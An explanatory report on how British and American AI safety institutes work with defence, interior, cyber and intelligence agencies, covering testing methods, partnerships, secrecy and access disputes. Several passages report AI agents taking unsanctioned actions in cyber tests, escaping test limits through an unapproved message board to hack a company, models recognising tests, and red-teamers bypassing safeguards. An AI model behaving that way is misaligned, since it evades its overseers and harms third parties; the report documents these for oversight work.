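# How AI safety institutes work with defence, interior and cyber security agencies

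## What are AI safety institutes, and why do they need defence and security agencies?

An AI safety institute is a government body, usually in a science or commerce ministry, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), grew out of a taskforce the government had announced that April. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since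 set up similar bodies.

AI safety institutes are civilian organisations. Many of their technical staff come from AI companies and universities, and know much more about language models than about nerve agents, hostile hacking groups or child abuse networks. Experts on those subjects mostly work for defence laboratories, interior ministries, cyber agencies and intelligence agencies. In this report, an institute's "security partner" is any such agency that works with it.

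Britain planned for such partners from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that first housed AISI, published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. The paper argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the tests require very sensitive knowledge, and it committed the institute to drawing on defence and national security specialists.

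DSIT's "only governments" argument is too strong for some subjects. AISI's first study of hacking relied on experts from Trail of Bits, a private security firm. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. Scale made it in partnership with the American institute, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls CAISSI. The argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons, because a private tester cannot lawfully hold the relevant design data without the state's permission.

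### What the institutes do

DSIT gave the British institute three functions: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It is not a regulator, cannot block a release, and does not certify any system as safe. The American institute initially focused more on standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce asked it to develop standards for testing and securing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for risks (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023).

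AISI reported that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in 2026. In July 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, when the government broke up DSIT. It also briefs the prime minister directly. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham asked the institute on 30 November 2026 to publish a letter its directors had written to him about the growing risks of AI.

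### How pre-deployment testing works

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses them by how dangerous they are likely to be, using rough indicators such as how much computing power went into training a model and how many people will be able to use it.

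The company then has to give the testers access, which it does voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. CAISI also relies on voluntary access, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Voluntary access can stop at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days.

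AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out four methods:

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow reading of what a model knows, and help the institute decide where to look harder.
- In red-teaming, experts in a subject spend time with the model, probing for dangerous abilities and trying to break its safeguards.
- Uplift studies measure how much more a person can achieve at a harmful task with the model than without it, for instance with only a search engine.
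- Agent tests give the model tools such as a web browser and a long task, and record how far it gets with little human help.

Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that developers often supply a version of their model with safeguards reduced or removed for national security tests. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn little about its capabilities, and a determined user may get past the refusals. When AISI and the company Faculty AI tried to bypass the safeguards on 2023 models, simple prompting worked immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

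Early results are also hard to interpret. For the 2023 hacking study, Trail of Bits divided a cyber attack into tasks, such as finding a weakness and extracting data, and its experts judged how well a language model did each one. They concluded that a model might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But the study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not measure uplift in the strict sense. In another early test, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The score alone does not show whether a model could answer the questions that hold back someone trying to make a weapon. Testers need someone who has studied real weapons programmes to tell them which questions those are.

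At the end the institute gives its findings to the company and to government. The company decides what to fix and when to release.

### The four kinds of security partner

A defence laboratory does scientific research for the armed forces. Britain's is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the science arm of the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists at Porton Down work with chemical warfare agents and dangerous pathogens to develop protection against them, so they know from practice which steps in making a weapon are hard and which published recipes fail. In the United States, scientists at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which design the country's nuclear weapons, have much of the comparable nuclear knowledge.

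An interior ministry, such as Britain's Home Office, is responsible for policing, counter-terrorism and usually borders. Through the police it learns how offenders operate, which frauds are spreading and what investigators find on seized devices. A civilian tester could guess how criminals might use a model, but would probably focus on what is technically interesting rather than what criminals do every day.

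A cyber agency helps government, companies and the public defend their computer systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles serious attacks on the country's networks, and it knows which defences fail in practice and which weaknesses are not yet public. An institute can measure whether a model finds flaws in test software, but the NCSC is better placed to judge what the same skill would do to a hospital or a water company. In April 2026 the public heard from both. AISI had just found that Anthropic's model Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than anything it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The government wrote to business leaders about AI-driven attacks, and the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, published a separate letter urging organisations to raise their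 defences.

An intelligence agency collects secret information about foreign states and other threats. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems, knows what foreign hackers can already do. Testers can use that knowledge as a baseline, because a model that writes a certain kind of attack code matters more if hostile groups could not previously write it. The NSA also wants access to "all" AI models, a top official said in August 2026, and it has taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

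The four kinds of agency overlap in how they are organised. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the NSA is part of the US defence department. An institute that asks for help with cyber defence may therefore be dealing with an organisation that also spies and breaks into foreign networks.

### What each side gives

The institute mainly contributes people who understand how models work and how tests of them go wrong. Security agencies compete for the same specialists, and few of them want a career where they can never publish. The institute also contributes test software. AISI's Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running evaluations, is used by several other national institutes and by independent evaluators, including in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

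CAISI also provides access to unreleased models. The commerce secretary designated it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing frontier AI, and in May 2026 it signed testing agreements with three more developers (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A company may well find it easier to show an unfinished product to a standards body than to a spy agency. But this access is the least secure of the institute's contributions because the NSA's role is growing, and an agency that gets models directly from developers no longer needs an intermediary.

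Security partners bring knowledge of real threats and experts who already have security clearance. They own secure buildings and computers that those experts can use, and they hold classified data that can make a general test precise. They may also have legal powers that a research body lacks. In Britain, for example, making a sexual image of a child is an offence unless a specific legal defence or authorisation applies, so researchers can't simply test whether a model will produce such images.

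AI safety institutes also help the agencies. The 2024 agreement between the American commerce and energy departments lets NIST and its institute share their staff's expertise with the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*.

### Forms of partnership

That agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two bodies intend to do together. These memoranda usually create no enforceable duties, but they settle practical matters such as what each side will share. Under this one, the two departments planned to develop classified tests of models' chemical and biological risks and to work on technology that protects personal and commercial data.

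A taskforce lets an institute work with several agencies at once. The American institute chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it formed in November 2024 with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health. The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

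In a joint team, staff from both sides work on the same problem day to day, as AISI's criminal misuse team does with the Home Office. In a secondment, one person moves to another organisation for a fixed period while their employer keeps their job open, so that they bring expertise with them and take some back. People also move permanently or for longer periods. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in mid-2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

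Partners can also share funding, with several bodies paying for work that serves all of them. The British budget of late 2026 did something close to this, providing £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A related arrangement is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, companies and universities that the British government launched in November 2024. Its members include Oxford University and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which describes the venture in *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. Commissioned research is a simpler arrangement, in which an institute or agency pays an outside group to answer a set question under a contract that specifies who owns the answer and who may see it.

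Institutes often use several of these forms at once. For example, CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow evaluators from across government to join the tests through the taskforce, and they provide for testing in classified environments.

### Classification, clearance and the problem of publishing

Classified information is information that the state restricts by law or rule. Officials mark it according to the damage its release would do. The United States has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers most ordinary government business.

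To read material at the higher levels, a person needs a security clearance, which the state grants after checking the applicant's identity, criminal record and, for more sensitive posts, finances and personal life. The checks can take months. The reader must also have a need to know the particular material, so even an official with the highest clearance has no right to browse another team's files.

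These rules limit who can test AI models, where they can do it and what they can ask. The United States grants security clearances only to its own citizens, with rare exceptions, which excludes many good machine-learning researchers. Secret material has to stay on separate computer networks in guarded rooms. A test question can be secret if it shows what the government knows about making a weapon, and testers may not enter a secret question into a model that runs on a company's ordinary servers. Either the developer installs the model on a secure government network, which means trusting the state with a very valuable product, or the experts write a harmless substitute question and accept a less exact answer.

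The hardest problem is publishing the results. Scientific work gains trust when others can read the method, repeat the work and find the mistakes. Security work often rules this out, because a report on which weapon-making steps a model explains well would show an attacker what to ask. There is also a reason to withhold unclassified test questions, because a developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them. AISI therefore keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of its results. Outsiders who read that a model gives little help with a dangerous task have to trust the institute, and the more a test relies on a security partner's secrets, the less of it they can check.

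## How does Britain's AI Security Institute work with the defence laboratory, the Home Office and the cyber agency?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He also announced that it would work with the defence laboratory (Dstl), the Home Office and the cyber agency (NCSC). The main account of these partnerships is the UK government's press release from that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The account is brief, with one sentence on the Dstl partnership.

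Ministers presented the new name as a clearer label for existing work. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) listed the priorities that the team had "always focussed on": the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics of the renaming attacked the exclusion of bias and freedom of speech from the remit. Kyle also told Parliament that AISI would test models from any country, whether open or closed, and share its research with allies.

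On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services. Ministers were therefore seeking commercial cooperation from a company whose models AISI tests and whose consent it needs to test them.

### What the government announced for each partner

Dstl's task is to help AISI assess the risks of frontier models. The government did not specify which risks, but they most likely involve chemical agents and dangerous pathogens, since Dstl has experience with both. Neither the press release nor Kyle's statement contains a staff number, a budget, a timetable or the text of an agreement with Dstl. AISI also leaves most of this subject out of its public research agenda. It says there that it will not cover the details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning research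 that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, as much of chemistry and biology can. An outsider cannot tell from these documents which tests Dstl's scientists helped to write, or whether they have used the models themselves.

The Home Office partnership is more concrete, because Kyle created a criminal misuse team for it. The team belongs to AISI and works with the Home Office on crime and security threats to British citizens. The government gave one example of what the team would work on, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and linked it to a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for making them. It did not announce how many people either side would supply, who would pay, or when the team would publish anything. In its research agenda, AISI calls work against such images an "emerging area", which suggests that the project was still at an early stage when AISI wrote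 the agenda.

Kyle was least specific about the NCSC. He said AISI would build on the agency's expertise as the national technical authority for cyber security, but he announced no joint team, funding or particular task. In October 2026, the government gave AISI and the NCSC the joint task of planning for incidents that involve AI agents.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Some of these organisations were already partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government had launched in November 2024. According to Sims, in *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research*, its contributing partners would include:

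- from defence and intelligence, Dstl, GCHQ and the NCSC
- from the rest of government, the Foreign Office, DSIT and AISI, which still had its old name
- from outside government, The Alan Turing Institute, Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes.

The Home Office is not on the list.

LASR started with £8.22 million from central government, about an eighth of AISI's budget for 2026 alone. Ministers called the model "catalytic", meaning they hoped a modest public sum would attract investment from companies. They also wanted LASR to work with other countries, beginning with NATO members and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

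LASR's subject partly overlaps with AISI's. The Alan Turing Institute says LASR deals with risks both "to and from AI". Risks to AI include attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data. Risks from AI include hackers' use of models, which AISI also tests for. LASR also has two economic aims, to build up the country's skills in AI security and to turn research into products, and neither is a main purpose of AISI.

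Kyle said in February 2025 that AISI would work alongside LASR, among other bodies. It is hard to judge from these accounts how much they have done together, because Sims does not break down the £8.22 million by member, and The Alan Turing Institute lists aims and participants but no completed projects. DSIT, one of LASR's founding members, no longer exists.

### Where AISI sits in government

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, in his first week as prime minister, and published accounts disagree about where the AI Security Institute (AISI) went. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that a letter from three ministers in September placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.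 In October, AISI still called itself a directorate of DSIT on its own website.

The fact sheet and the ministers' letter are compatible. The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet is a new body that contains the prime minister's staff and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and the cabinet. AISI belongs to this body, and its website was out of date.

The move put AISI closer to the prime minister, but it also spread the officials AISI deals with across different departments. Responsibility for cyber security policy went to the culture department under Lisa Nandy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both the prime minister's office and the business department. Shortly after the change, Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that it was unclear how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee from day to day.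 Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in tech policy would suddenly have to speak to "three times as many people" as before.

The new arrangement could also help AISI, because the Cabinet Office's backing could get it the cooperation it needs from the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, both of which are much larger. Ball recalls that the Government Digital Service, created in 2011 to modernise online public services, succeeded early on because the Cabinet Office could push reluctant departments to cooperate. It's too early to know whether the same backing has helped AISI.

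The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet also contains the new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce that AISI grew out of. Lord Vallance chairs the new taskforce, whose job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy, including economic growth and the use of AI in public services. On 30 November Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, so ministers now have a regular place to discuss AISI's warnings alongside the case for growth.

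Jade Leung connects the institute to the Taskforce. She helped to establish AISI and held two full-time roles, as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 the government announced that she would give up both at the end of the month for personal reasons, and would become vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). She was also to take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her new roles give the Taskforce an adviser who knows AISI's tests first-hand. But the Taskforce was also supposed to have the support of the prime minister's AI adviser, and her departure left that job empty. The government promised a successor "in due course".

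### Planning with the NCSC for incidents involving AI agents

Two events in July 2026 showed why the government might need a plan for agents that go wrong. AISI found that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of a cyber test. It found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In the same month, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, described that incident in a letter to Narayan and asked whether Britain's requirements for reporting such incidents were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

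On 12 October the government announced that it was working with AISI and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published jointly by the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the culture department, warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies the government has planned for.

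The NCSC knows whom to call at a hospital trust or a power company and how to contain an intruder, but its methods were developed for human attackers, who need sleep and usually want something. AISI has watched agents break out of tests, and can advise on whether an agent is likely to copy itself, hide its tracks or stop when its developer withdraws access. A response plan needs both organisations and the developer, who may be the only one able to switch the model off.

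The government also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, where an agent does something dangerous but causes no damage. AISI's July tests would be an example. One way to introduce such reporting could be through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That may be too slow for agents if they move as fast as the government fears.

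The October announcement describes planning still in progress. It gives no timetable for the agent work and does not divide the tasks between AISI and the NCSC. Extra money went to pilots that use AI to find weaknesses in government systems, a different strand of the NCSC's work.

Six weeks later, a cyber attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but added that the investigation was still under way. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). Some of that increase may be because victims and investigators have become better at spotting AI.

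### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the day before Burnham asked them to publish it. They said they believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would work on much more capable systems.

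One reason for their concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell thought this had come much closer in recent months, because companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models.

The figures on hacking matter most to the NCSC. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete on its own. Woollacott reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. The strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, the change from eight months to five raises the growth in task length from about 2.8 times to more than five times. A cyber test that an NCSC expert finds very difficult in January may therefore be of little use by December, and the agencies have to keep supplying harder ones.

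The letter also gives a reason to doubt the tests. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would outside. An explanation of a step in making a weapon would still show that the model knows that step. But if the model refuses or does the task badly, Dstl and the Home Office can be less sure that it would do the same outside the test.

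Burnham argued in the letter for an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This will add a lot of work for the people who also run the tests that Dstl, the Home Office and the NCSC rely on.

### No power to demand a model

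AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, but companies have often given it access voluntarily. In an October 2025 answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) reported that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. Outsiders cannot check which models it has not tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing.

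The weakness became obvious in September 2026, during the interruption that followed the White House's request, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might keep new models from AISI. In November the Commons business committee listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

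The last of these would be a problem even with perfect access. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released "the model" regardless. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the minister confirmed AISI had tested both models before launch. Dstl's scientists may be the best people in the country to judge how much such instructions would help a terrorist, but the company decides whether their judgement should delay a release.

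In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London in October 2026, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the 1830s. Narayan said that early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors to enforce them. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent. Britain now has inspectors for AI but no equivalent law for them to enforce.

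One reason ministers have given for leaving the law as it is is that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave this reason in July 2025 when a member of Parliament asked about statutory powers for AISI. A medical regulator, for example, would handle AI in hospitals. This makes sense for a faulty diagnostic tool, but less sense for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a nerve agent, since no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself.

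Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the stronger argument against compulsory testing in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his view that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it alone required testing, because companies in the United States and China develop most of them. Narayan had been more open to compulsory testing in the summer, when he defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation.

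Reynolds is right that Britain is in a weak position. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, the country hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Its access to frontier models rests on commercial relationships that the companies can change or end. The voluntary system has the same problem because it depends on the same relationships. The disagreement is over whether a developer would give up its British customers to avoid a test it already takes voluntarily. Most companies seem unlikely to do so if the test is quick and the institute keeps their secrets. A British law would have been less useful in September, though, because the companies were responding to a request from their own government.

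The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). This would solve the access problem but create a new one for the security partners. A regulator that blocks a product normally has to give reasons, which the company can challenge. If the main evidence came from Dstl's classified knowledge of weapons, the regulator would have to defend its decision without revealing that knowledge.

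For now, Dstl, the Home Office and the NCSC can use AISI's early access to models only while companies agree to provide it. AISI also can't make a developer install a model on a classified network, which Dstl would need for its most sensitive questions. If a company withdraws, the partners can wait for the public release, but that version has its safeguards on.

They can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the NCSC could test only open-weight models, it would learn what a new generation of models could do to British networks several months after the first of them appeared. Dstl could study what information about weapons such models can provide, but not how well the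 safeguards on a new closed model work.

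## How does the United States divide AI testing between Commerce, the Pentagon and Homeland Security?

The American institute, now called CAISI, began with a single group for all its security partners, whereas Britain's made a separate arrangement with each. On 20 November 2024 the institute, then a one-year-old office in the Commerce Department, formed and chaired the TRAINS Taskforce for joint testing with the Pentagon, the nuclear weapons laboratories and the NSA. In June 2026 President Trump instead gave the NSA the central role in classified tests of AI's hacking ability, and in October he gave the White House's AI portfolio to the director of national intelligence.

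### The TRAINS Taskforce

According to NIST, the founding members outside Commerce came from four departments:

- The Defense Department sent the NSA and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into the armed forces.
- The Energy Department joined with ten of its national laboratories.
- The Department of Homeland Security joined with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks.
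- The Department of Health and Human Services sent the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The ten laboratories that NIST listed include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons, as well as Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, where most research is unclassified. Several run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so they can host a large model on government machines.

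The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST did not mention crime, which AISI studies with the Home Office. No police or justice agency was a founding member.

The taskforce grew from six agencies to more than ten by May 2026. The original six include Commerce itself and count the NSA separately from the Pentagon. NIST did not name the newer members, so outsiders cannot tell which subjects the taskforce gained the most expertise in.

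### Who was supposed to test what

President Biden had set out the division of labour four weeks before the taskforce began, in National Security Memorandum 25. The White House assigned the main tests of commercial models as follows:

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | AI Safety Institute (Commerce) | NSA, in coordination with the institute |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, in coordination with the institute and the NSA |
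| Chemical and biological weapons | AI Safety Institute (Commerce) | Energy Department pilot project, with threat information from Homeland Security |

If a developer offered the government a new model under this scheme, the institute would ask it unclassified questions about hacking, chemistry and biology, and test how well it could act on its own. The NSA would run classified tests of whether the model could speed up a cyber attack. The Energy Department would test the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The department had 30 days after receiving its first model to finish an initial evaluation. Homeland Security would help the other agencies interpret the chemical and biological results in light of real threats.

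Every agency that tested a model had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If a model turned out to be seriously dangerous, the institute would tell the developer and recommend fixes, so a company would deal with only one office.

The plan's exception for secrecy was a weakness. If the NSA found something too sensitive for the institute's staff, it could send them a summary or nothing. The plan also depended on developers agreeing to take part.

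When the Pentagon or an intelligence agency wants to use an AI system, it has to find out whether the system is reliable enough for the job. Biden's memorandum left those tests to the agency concerned and gave the institute no part in them. The Pentagon therefore had an interest in testing both whether a model would help America's enemies and whether it would help America's own forces.

### From safety institute to CAISI

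In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Lutnick narrowed the subjects of the tests. Under Biden's memorandum the institute could also examine risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also told it to compare American models with those of rival countries, and to look for back doors in the rivals' models, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider control them. CAISI was also to oppose foreign regulation of American technology that the administration considered burdensome.

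The centre's place among the agencies changed much less. Lutnick kept it as industry's main contact in government and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It would still work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, and it still chaired TRAINS. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the centre went on testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, although many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development.

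CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. Officials reportedly pushed him out, according to Axios. Chris Fall replaced him, but in a letter to Lutnick that August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the centre lacked permanent leadership. The lack of a settled leader probably weakened CAISI in its dealings with the NSA, because the White House was deciding who should test what during the same months.

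### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's instructions. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, giving it agreements with five of the main American developers.

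The agreements cover tests before and after release, and joint research. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. PYMNTS describes all 40 as pre-deployment tests, but NIST's wording is less specific, so its figure may include tests of models that were already public. The figure also doesn't show how thorough the tests were, since a quick set of automated questions and several weeks of expert probing could each count as one evaluation.

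The agreements also provide for classified tests, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. NIST did not report how many of the 40 evaluations used classified material.

### Commerce against the intelligence agencies

CAISI removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website within days. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, repeated the Washington Post's explanation that the White House had shown some "sensitivity" about it. Post reporters Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku then described an administration "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). According to Defense One (2026), the White House had proposed an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials were resisting.

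The security agencies were already preparing to do more of their own testing. Jamison (2026) reported on 18 May in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* that the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted companies to propose an evaluation harness, software that runs a model through a series of tests and records the results. The government would define the accompanying benchmarks, or standard sets of tests.

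One argument for having intelligence agencies test AI models is that they already have the knowledge of threats, secure buildings and cleared staff that CAISI has to borrow from its partners. They can also act quickly. If an NSA team finds that a model can break a widely used system, it can start protecting military networks without waiting for another department's report. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos before the administration had settled who should lead.

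Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA the most capable hacking tools. That is a reason to give the agency access, which it could have early without being in charge of the tests. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reports that Himes also wanted a role for Commerce.

The case for Commerce rests partly on its skill at measurement. Someone who understands hacking can recognise a dangerous attack, but designing a test that gives reliable results and compares models fairly takes different expertise. CAISI is part of the national measurement agency and, as Lawfare points out, had a head start in building AI tests. Commerce's capacity was more doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that advises on science policy, found in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's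 AI Agenda* that nearly two fifths of the recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan involved Commerce. The federation praised the department's record but warned of "immense institutional challenges" in doing so much.

Supporters of Commerce can also argue that developers trust it more. Anthropic refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a company in this position has reason to prefer a standards body. However, DiMolfetta reports that the NSA obtained exceptions and was using Mythos experimentally despite the dispute. Anthropic might still be slower to give the agency an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

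Openness should be Commerce's clearest advantage, because CAISI can publish unclassified results for outside researchers to check, though only if the White House allows it. By June 2026 there were reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House asking for an explanation.

The NSA's case seems strong on cyber attacks but is much weaker on biological and chemical weapons, where the most relevant experts work for the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the health agencies. A single evaluation centre inside the intelligence community would still have needed experts from all of them.

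### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, Trump rejected an order that would have asked developers for 90 days of early access, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that asked for 30 days. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

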